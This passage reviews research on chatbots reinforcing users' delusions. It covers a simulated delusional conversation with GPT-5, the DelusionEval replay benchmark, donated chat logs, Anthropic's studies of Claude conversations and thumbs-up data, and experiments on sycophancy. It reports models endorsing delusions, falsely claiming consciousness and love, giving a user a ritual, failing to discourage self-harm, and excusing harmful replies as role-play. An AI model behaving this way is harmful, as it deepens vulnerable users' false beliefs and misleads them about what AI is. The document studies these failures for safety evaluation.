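Nicholls and colleagues directly tested how a delusional conversation history affects a chatbot. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation of about 30,000 tokens with GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website. By turn 50, the chatbot was discussing Lee's odd perceptions as possible signs of the simulation. By the end, it had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of the evidence. Lee by then believed that he could edit reality.

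Five models then answered test messages from Lee after none, 50 or all 116 of these turns. For example, he wants to stop taking his psychiatric medication, plans to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist, or says his reflection is a separate being. Each model answered twelve such messages at all three lengths, and four more that made sense only after the full conversation.

Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on ten behaviours, without knowing which model had written them. The risk score averages four of these: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages another four: challenging the delusion, showing concern, recommending outside help, and calming the conversation down.

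| Model | Risk score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rose from 0.77 to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116 | Fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose from 0.90 to 2.08 after 116 turns | No significant change |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.65 with no history; no significant change | No significant change |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns | Rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |
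| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low throughout; no significant change | Rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |

The same history therefore made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous and GPT-5.2 and Claude more protective. Even without a history, Grok confirmed that a double was haunting Lee's mirror and gave him a ritual to perform. Its risk score rose with history, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

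GPT-4o's last increase, from 1.50 to 2.12, needs a small correction because the full-conversation figure seems to include three test messages that the models didn't get at the shorter lengths. GPT-4o's overall average of 1.51 only works out if those messages are included. Even if GPT-4o had scored the maximum of 3 on all three, its average on the twelve shared messages would be 1.90, so the score still rose. The researchers' significance test used only the shared messages.

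### How the models used the history

With no history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but after the full conversation it called itself an emergent mind. Its responses weren't fully safe even without the history, since it suggested a paranormal investigator for the problem with the mirror.

Gemini often recognized that something was wrong, but expressed its concern in the terms of the delusion. After 50 turns, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilizers because they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches. Its score for challenging the delusion had dropped from 1.75 to 0.25. When the researchers told it that the conversation was a test, Gemini accurately described its own failures, including that it had missed signs of a mental health crisis. So at least one model was capable of recognizing the danger but didn't use that ability during the delusional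 conversation.

GPT-5.2 became safer because the conversation history gave it more information. Without that history, when Lee claimed to be an administrator of the simulation, the model treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. It also suggested perceptual tests that might disprove the simulation, although a person with Lee's beliefs could easily read the results as proof. After 50 turns, it refused to design experiments, explaining that his interpretations were becoming fixed. In other replies, it quoted his earlier statements as warning signs.

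GPT-5.2 and Claude were both given endorsements written by GPT-5 as if they were their own, and both apologized for them. Claude often broke off with a phrase such as "I need to pause here", admitted that it had helped build the delusion, and directed Lee to other people. Models may tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, but these two could overcome that tendency, though Claude didn't always. After the full conversation, it once told Lee that the awakening and the log were real while trying to stop him from recruiting followers, and it once answered as Anima.

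Grok's replies hint that what a message contains can have the same effect as a long conversation. Grok said it had no emotions when it was asked, with no conversation history, whether it returned Lee's love. It declared its love when the researchers added the name Anima and a reference to shared discoveries to the message. These additions gave Grok a role to play without any earlier replies to copy. But they also implied a shared past, so Grok may have been matching its reply to a history that wasn't in the conversation.

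Grok sometimes wrote in its reasoning that Lee seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. This fits the explanation that chatbots continue a story, and OpenAI's concern that ChatGPT might mistake a dangerous belief for role-play. People with delusions about spirits or simulations naturally use the vocabulary of horror or science fiction, so they may unintentionally lead a chatbot to treat their beliefs as role-play.

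The experiment has several limits:

- Nicholls and colleagues collected one reply for each combination of model, length and message. They repeated two combinations five more times and got mostly similar answers, but that is a small check.
- All the history comes from one role-played conversation about one delusion. Another patient, or a slower build-up, might affect the models differently.
- The raters could tell how much history a model had received. A single person scored 135 of the 195 replies, though agreement was high on those that several people scored.
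- GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's side of the history. Claude might never have reached the point that Lee and GPT-5 had reached by turn 50.

### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues built the replay tests in *DelusionEval* from 18 people's chat logs, which the next section examines. The tests use 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each. A model had to answer every user message in a history, and each time it was given the original conversation up to that point.

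The table gives the percentage of replies that another model, GPT-5.1, judged to show each behaviour. Each column uses the histories that the researchers chose for that behaviour.

| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Uses mystical themes | Misrepresents its sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 92.6 | 81.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 85.3 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 80.6 | 45.4 |
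| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 51.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 41.1 | 13.9 |

Moore and colleagues group these three behaviours with a fourth, misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, in a "delusional" category. The rate for this category was 86.2% in the original transcripts and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's score comes from mystical language. It endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80, in conversations where the original chatbot had usually endorsed one.

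Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-4o scored 50.3% in the delusional category, worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo's 32.3%. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason lowered its score by only 2.6 points, within the margin of error. Qwen3.5's written reasoning suggests why thinking longer may not help. The model often justified a harmful reply by classifying the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

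### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

To test the effect of length, the researchers took the same histories and added up to 400 earlier messages from the original conversations. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no added messages, and in 41.1% with 350. OpenAI's warning about long conversations therefore seems to have still applied to a model from March 2026, at least through the API. (OpenAI announced its improvements for long conversations two months later.)

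A failure here means the model didn't actively discourage self-harm. GPT-5.4 never helped with self-harm in the main test. The user could also have stated suicidal intent several messages earlier, so some failures may be harmless replies to a message about something else.

The 11-point increase may also partly reflect a change in the sample. The 30.0% figure matches GPT-5.4's rate on all 40 histories for this behaviour, which came from six people. The 41.1% figure can include only histories with at least 350 earlier messages, because the researchers excluded those that began too near the start of a conversation. People in these longer conversations may have been more distressed or more attached to the chatbot.

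A longer history usually also contains more bad replies for the model to copy. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$y=\alpha+\beta_d\,\frac{N}{100}+\beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the reply shows a behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that show the same behaviour. The coefficient $\beta_d$ estimates the effect of adding 100 messages when $p$ stays the same.

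By this estimate, 100 more messages added about 4 percentage points of delusional behaviour and about 6 points of romantic or friendly attachment, and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4 points. The effects on sycophancy and on helping with harm were too small to distinguish from zero. If the relationship is linear, as the regression assumes, 400 more messages would add about 16 points of delusional behaviour, roughly doubling GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% but leaving it far below the rate in the transcripts.

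The chatbot's own accumulated bad replies therefore don't explain the whole effect. But the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the regression doesn't control for the other things in the added messages: everything the user wrote, any names and roles the two had invented, and the chatbot's other kinds of bad reply.

The result for sycophancy is informative because critics often blame flattery for delusional conversations. Nicholls and colleagues likewise found that praise for the user wasn't consistently associated with risk. Some of the most harmful replies contained no praise but treated the delusion as true.

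The judge, GPT-5.1, is another source of uncertainty. In an earlier check, it agreed with the majority of human raters on about 80% of labels, but its kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was a moderate 0.51 out of 1. The judge's errors matter less for comparing conversation lengths if they are equally common at each length, but a judge that also reads the history may label the same reply differently when the history is longer. The 18 people contributed between 3 and 99 histories each, though leaving out any one of them didn't reverse the main comparisons between models.

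### Why GPT-4o scored below its own transcripts

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the chatbot replies in the original histories, yet its rate of delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% in the transcripts to 50.3% in the replay. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected harmful passages. If a chatbot gives a delusional reply to a certain message half the time, researchers who keep only the conversations in which it did so will find a rate of 100% in the transcripts. If they then send the same message to the unchanged chatbot again, they will find a rate of about 50%.

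For this reason, comparing GPT-5.4's 15.6% with the transcripts' 86.2% exaggerates the improvement. Comparing it with GPT-4o's 50.3% is fairer, because both models answered the same messages in the same test. GPT-5.4's rate is still less than a third of GPT-4o's.

Selection may not explain the entire drop. The replay used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the updates that Sam Altman called too sycophantic, and some of the transcripts may come from later versions. In the original conversations, ChatGPT may also have given the model memories from other conversations, a system prompt, and messages earlier than the 20 in the replay. Moore and colleagues conclude that their test may underestimate how often real products behave this way.

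*DelusionEval* could also overestimate how much chatbots reinforce delusions, because it uses the API. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions more through the API than on the ChatGPT website.

### Tests in which the model writes its own side

Replay tests don't capture how a model's replies change what the user writes next, but shorter tests with simulated users do. In Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, one model plays the user and another judges the tested model on nine kinds of behaviour. Moore and colleagues report that every model tested on Spiral-Bench reinforced delusions to some extent. They also cite *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated delusional conversations to measure how well various interventions reduce the problem.

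According to Nicholls and colleagues, tests that lengthen the conversation typically last 8 to 20 turns, and several have found that risk builds gradually. These findings are useful evidence that a model can get worse within a conversation it helped to write. They can't show why, because the conversation grows longer at the same time as the user becomes more deluded and the chatbot's mistakes accumulate.

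### Why one study found safer replies and the other riskier ones

GPT-5.2 became safer with more history in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became riskier in *DelusionEval*. The results may differ because the models differ or because the studies compare different parts of the conversation. GPT-5.2 improved when its history went from zero to 50 turns, which gave it the first evidence that Lee was ill. Its safety score was then 2.71 out of 3, which left little room for further improvement. The histories in *DelusionEval* already contain up to 20 messages before the researchers add more, so GPT-5.4 could have had evidence that something was wrong before the length test began.

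Both results would make sense if early context helps a good model recognize a delusion and later context slowly draws it in. Claude's safety score followed this pattern, rising by 0.83 after 50 turns and then falling by 0.32 after 116, but one model's scores on a dozen or so messages are weak support. *DelusionEval* also goes further. If the added messages are as long as the others, 350 of them contain about 49,000 words, more than twice as many as Lee's whole conversation. (Even that is less than 5% of what Brooks and ChatGPT wrote.)

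The final messages also differ, because Nicholls and colleagues wrote theirs to describe an obvious clinical problem, which gives a careful model something to respond to. Real users often send messages that mean little by themselves. One person in *DelusionEval* wrote only "Of course", and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with a map of a "Great Weave" that connects the multiverse. The latest message contained so little that the model had to rely on the earlier conversation, which was delusional.

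The table compares what changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | Length | Delusional content | Chatbot's earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholls and colleagues | Increased | Increased | Increased |
| *DelusionEval* with added messages | Increased | Probably increased | Partly held constant by statistics |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Same limit for all subjects | Varied with the subject | Not controlled |

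None of these experiments varies length alone. Nicholls and colleagues say that an equally long but ordinary conversation would be unlikely to do the same harm. The coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis* support this, though only up to 15 turns. The harm doesn't require a long conversation either, as the Times reporters found with short excerpts from Brooks's chat. A long delusional history can make some models much worse, but researchers haven't shown that the number of messages matters apart from what the messages contain.

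The chatbot's own earlier errors do seem to affect its later answers. In the memory experiments by Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with the full conversation in its context was about three times as likely to give a sycophantic answer to a moral question when the chatbot had agreed with the user as when it had firmly corrected them. Those conversations involved ordinary disagreements rather than delusions, but a researcher could run the same test on Lee's conversation by rewriting Anima's replies as corrections and leaving Lee's messages unchanged.

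## Logs of real conversations

The histories in *DelusionEval* come from chat logs that people donated after a chatbot had harmed them. Researchers have also studied these logs directly to see how often chatbots reinforced delusions and how each side's messages affected the other's. Anthropic has instead used software to search large samples of ordinary Claude conversations for similar problems. The donated logs cover months of conversations from a few people, all of whom were harmed, while Anthropic's samples cover all kinds of users but only one conversation at a time.

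### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time. One person supplied 31% of all the messages, so the researchers calculated most rates for each person and then averaged them.

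After reading the logs, the researchers defined 28 behaviours to look for. They used Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each behaviour fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context. Human raters checked 560 messages and agreed with Gemini on 78% of them, but its accuracy varied widely between behaviours.

| Chatbot behaviour | Average share of chatbot messages | Gemini's positive labels that human raters confirmed |
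|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Uses mystical or science-fiction themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Misrepresents its sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The 37.5% for grand significance is one of the least reliable figures. If human raters rejected Gemini's labels at the same rate across all the logs as they did in the check, the true share would be closer to 12%. The raters also often disagreed with each other about this behaviour. The rate for endorsing delusions is more reliable, though its check also covered only 20 messages.

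Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots did so at almost twice that rate. Chatbot messages are usually longer, as they were in Brooks's case, so each one has more room for an endorsement. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the chatbots were leading. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often chatbots endorse delusions in general.

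The chatbots' safety behaviour was inconsistent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases. Gemini labelled the chatbot as encouraging or enabling self-harm in 9.9% of cases, but human raters confirmed only three of the ten such labels they checked. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% of cases according to one part of the paper and 17% according to another. Either rate would be alarming, but the logs contain only 82 such messages, from few participants.

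### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. They suggest that such tactics may lead to excessive use, whatever companies say about their goals.

Their regression can't show this. For each message, it predicts the number of messages remaining, $R$, from whether the message shows a behaviour ($A=1$) and what fraction of the conversation is already over ($f$):

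$$\log R=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2f+\varepsilon.$$

But a conversation of $L$ messages has $R=(1-f)L$ messages left after a fraction $f$ of them. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, and one of 500 has 250 left. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The result means that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. The same result could occur if romance developed only after hundreds of messages and didn't make conversations any longer.

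Differences between people could also produce the correlation. Someone who treats a chatbot as a partner will probably write more romantic messages and talk for longer. Comparing each person's romantic conversations with their other ones would remove some of this problem, but the regression doesn't do that.

Chat logs can't show whether engagement metrics led to a chatbot's romantic replies, even if those replies did prolong conversations, because the logs don't record a company's reward signals or release decisions. The chatbot may often have been reciprocating. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. It may also have been continuing a story; one participant fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot.

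### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* studies nearly the same logs but reduces each message to one label, which records whether it endorses a delusion. Its statistical model assumes that every endorsement makes later endorsements more likely, on both sides, and that this influence fades exponentially. If $p$ is the probability that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion, then

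$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{user}}z_{\text{user}}+\beta_{\text{self}}z_{\text{self}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{user}}$ is the sum of the remaining influence of the user's earlier endorsements, $z_{\text{self}}$ is the same sum for the chatbot's own earlier endorsements, and each $\beta$ measures the strength of that influence. A similar equation predicts the user's next message, so there are four paths of influence in all.

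| Path | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | One endorsement multiplies the odds on the next turn by about | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. The user's influence on the chatbot starts high, at 5.68, but more than three-quarters of it has faded by the time the chatbot replies. It is still the strongest influence on the next message. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's influence on itself is much larger than any other, because it fades slowly and new endorsements keep adding to it. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence alone raised the odds of an endorsement more than sevenfold.

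This model fits the logs better than one without the path from chatbot to user, which is the evidence that chatbots influence users. But the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, improved by only about 1%. The improvement is highly statistically significant, but with 390,447 messages, even a small improvement would be significant.

The paper describes its results as temporal dependence, meaning that earlier messages help to predict later ones. Temporal dependence is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it. If a user discusses a theory of consciousness for an hour and then asks for help with a shopping list, the user's and chatbot's endorsements of the theory will cluster in the first hour even if neither influences the other. The labelling could add to this clustering. The software read the three messages before each one it labelled, so a delusional message may have made the next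 one look delusional too. The labels also record only what users wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

### Where the loop could be broken

If the estimates reflect real influence, the best place to intervene is the chatbot's tendency to repeat its own endorsements. In the statistical model, a typical participant's chatbot endorses a delusion in about 7% of its messages when neither it nor the user has endorsed one recently. If the chatbot has been endorsing one in every message, the probability is about 80%, even when the user has stopped mentioning it. After five chatbot messages in a row without an endorsement, the probability falls to about 18%. Keeping the chatbot from endorsing the delusion for a few turns might therefore make later endorsements less likely, as long as the user didn't set them off again.

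*The Dynamics of Delusion* recommends testing both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did recover in the replay tests by Nicholls and colleagues. But the statistical model covers only endorsements, so it can't be used to compare an open correction with a change of subject. A correction might also drive the user away or provoke an argument.

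The estimates also complicate the claim about long contexts. A single endorsement loses half its influence on the chatbot in about two and a half turns, so one from a hundred turns earlier has almost none. On this account, a delusion lasts through a long conversation because the chatbot keeps renewing it. But the model behind these estimates has exponential fading built in, so it could easily fail to detect a slow effect that builds over hundreds of messages, such as the one the tests in *DelusionEval* suggest.

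### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models instead of human readers. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

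The potential to distort the user's beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). This category includes replies that confirm a delusion, such as a belief in a government plot, but also replies that contain fabricated information. The potential was moderate in about 1 in 245 conversations, as when the chatbot validates a questionable belief, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

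Because the problem is so rare, even a very accurate classifier can misstate how common it is. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of its severe ratings would be mistakes. In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that could be true even if it often confused moderate cases with severe ones. The study probably also missed some real cases, since its initial filter removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

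The descriptions of the severe cases closely resemble the donated logs. In one group of cases, Claude told users that social media activity and technical glitches proved that people were persecuting them, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Across conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was validating what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation and sought another.

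The study also found signs that users had adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, in 0.048% of conversations. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Claude may have changed these users' minds, but some may have been convinced before the conversation began.

### Which conversations users approved of

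Claude users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to 563,612 such interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% overall. The rate was higher when the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions was moderate or severe.

Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. This is partly because expressions of regret were one of the signs used to identify these cases. Someone who has accepted a delusion has nothing to regret yet, so the company can't detect the problem from their ratings.

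Users' ratings favoured conversations in which Claude had validated questionable beliefs. This is the most direct field evidence for the claim about approval, because the raters were real users judging replies to their own messages, rather than crowdworkers or simulated clients, and they used the same kind of button that OpenAI turned into a reward signal.

The study compares different conversations, but training depends on how users would rate different replies to the same message. People who discuss spiritual experiences with Claude might give a thumbs-up more often whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes that explanation less likely, but they could not see how the same users would have rated a correction.

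Timing may also explain part of the gap. Problem conversations became more common during 2025, and so did thumbs-up clicks in general. From June to October 2025, users gave a thumbs-up to about 83% of all rated interactions. Conversations from those months would therefore exceed the overall average by about three points even if users were indifferent to having their beliefs validated.

These results also don't show that Anthropic trained Claude on the clicks. Sharma and colleagues warn that such feedback could create bad incentives if a company used it to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), but they don't say that Anthropic did so. They do say that human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants, but that feedback could come from people paid to compare replies. OpenAI, by contrast, has acknowledged training on clicks but doesn't appear to have published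 a comparison like this one for ChatGPT.

### Whether a preference model penalizes such replies

The same researchers tested a preference model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which an assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a bad reply. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used best-of-$N$ selection to see which ones the preference model favoured.

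Stronger selection with the preference model barely changed how often bad replies appeared. In terms of Shapira's theorem, bad and good replies had about the same average weight. The preference model therefore didn't favor bad replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them either. If Claude already endorsed a false belief some of the time, it would probably keep doing so after training with this preference model.

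The overall result could hide opposite effects, because the 360 conversations mix conspiracy theories and grandiose delusions with much milder problems. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies told the user to eat, and the preference model favoured the one that gave orders over the one that left the decision to the user. If the model rewarded bossy replies in conversations like this but penalized support for delusions, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Sharma and colleagues also found that their grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. Separate results for the conversations about delusions would be much more informative.

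### The rise after May 2025

Among interactions that users rated thumbs up or down, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but remained below 10% of the total. The share with signs that users had adopted false beliefs rose to about 1% by August and then fell partway back.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase. Sharma and colleagues note the timing but don't attribute the increase to the new models or to any other single cause. The increase continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have had its full effect almost at once. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because problems also became more common within those subjects.

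Several other explanations are possible. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started using it or rating its replies. As Claude got better at coding, fewer people may also have clicked thumbs-down over broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample even if they had not become more common. The share of rated interactions about software did fall over the period.

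The researchers were right not to name a cause, but memory for teams at work can't have started the sharp increase, because Anthropic announced the feature about three months later, in September 2025. To test whether the new models were responsible, Anthropic could give the old and new models the same conversations from before May 2025 and compare their replies.

### A million conversations in 2026

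Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a follow-up study of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, the researchers found about 38,000 in which the user asked what to do in their own life. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures can't be compared with the 0.076% from December, because the grader counted much milder faults, such as agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

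Spirituality, the subject closest to the grandiose delusions in the earlier study, had the highest rate of sycophancy. Anthropic instead concentrated on relationships, where the total number of sycophantic conversations was highest because far more people ask for guidance. This is a sensible way to help the most users, but it could delay work on a rarer and more dangerous problem.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. This fits the idea that models give way under pressure, but one of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude could fail only if the user pushed back.

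To reduce the problem, Anthropic used preference training on artificial conversations based on the ways users push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude, rather than users, graded them against the company's written principles. For testing, Anthropic took real conversations from the thumbs data in which older models had been sycophantic and replayed part of each one to the new models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training contributed, because many other things changed between the two models.

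### What the logs leave out

Neither set of logs shows clearly what memory contributed. An exported ChatGPT conversation can include messages that the user never saw, such as system instructions and context that the product added. Moore and colleagues left these out of their analysis. If ChatGPT mentioned a user's cosmic mission at the start of a new chat, someone reading only the visible text couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had generated the idea anew or taken it from a stored note.

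Some users carried delusions from one conversation to the next without relying on a memory feature, so turning it off wouldn't have stopped them. One of the 19 participants asked ChatGPT for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who kept "memory files" for an AI partner, with its name, anniversary dates and their shared history.

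Logs that omit the system instructions create a similar problem. A company can change these instructions overnight, as OpenAI did during the April 2025 episode, and the same model may then behave differently. A researcher who sees only the messages could mistake the effect of that change for the effect of a longer conversation or a new kind of user.

The donated logs also lack a comparison group of people who talked for just as long about similar subjects and came to no harm. Researchers would need logs from such a group to learn which chatbot behaviours are linked to harm. If chatbots praised both groups equally often, praise alone couldn't explain why only one group was harmed. Anthropic's samples include plenty of unharmed users, but the researchers looked at each conversation separately and didn't know what happened to anyone afterwards. Anthropic says transcripts can't show whether Claude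 changed anyone's mind or whom users would have asked instead of Claude, and it proposes follow-up interviews.

When a ChatGPT user asks for a new version of a reply, the export keeps both versions as separate branches. Moore and colleagues followed only one branch of each conversation, but the others may contain some of the most useful evidence on the claim about approval. Comparing the branches would show whether users who rejected a correction went on with a reply that endorsed their delusion. People ask for new versions for many reasons, but this would at least compare replies to the same message from the same person, which isn't possible with the thumbs data.

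## Experiments on people and clinical records

Most of the evidence so far concerns what chatbots write. To find out whether their replies change what people believe, researchers have to give different replies to similar people and then question them. Several groups have done this with sycophantic chatbots, but their participants discussed quarrels, politics and number puzzles. The evidence about people who became delusional comes mainly from medical records, which can't show what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

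### Who was right in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

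| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views about their own quarrels. But a full-point difference after one short conversation is still large. Sycophantic replies also made participants less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute (50%, compared with 75% after critical replies).

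A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were. Training a model for warmth can make it endorse more false beliefs, but in this experiment the endorsement changed people's minds regardless of tone. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warning users about sycophancy removed most of the harm, but that warning was much more specific than an "AI" label.

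Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. The replies that left people more convinced also earned better ratings, which supports part of the case against training on approval. Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, whereas Anthropic's data on thumbs-up clicks came from different users having different conversations. However, the experiment compared agreement with disapproval, so it doesn't show that people would prefer flattery to a tactful correction.

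The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The differences in the table could therefore mean that flattery made people more certain, criticism made them less certain, or both.

### Comparisons with no chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to use no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

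The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version moderated their choices less, but it didn't push people further apart than no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

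The participants' choices became more moderate, which seriously challenges the idea that a sycophantic chatbot always makes people more extreme. This was probably because the chatbot also gave them useful information. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. A chatbot has less useful information to offer someone who is using it to invent a theory, particularly if it keeps supplying false evidence. Despite their more moderate choices, the participants also became more confident in their decisions, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations.

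In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect in these experiments, while models deliberately made more agreeable or disagreeable sometimes changed people's attitudes.

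Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, like those in Cheng's, preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people enjoy agreement up to a point and ordinary chatbots are already close to that point. In that case, a company that follows its users' preferences would have reason to keep its chatbot agreeable but little reason to make it more so.

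### Certainty without discovery

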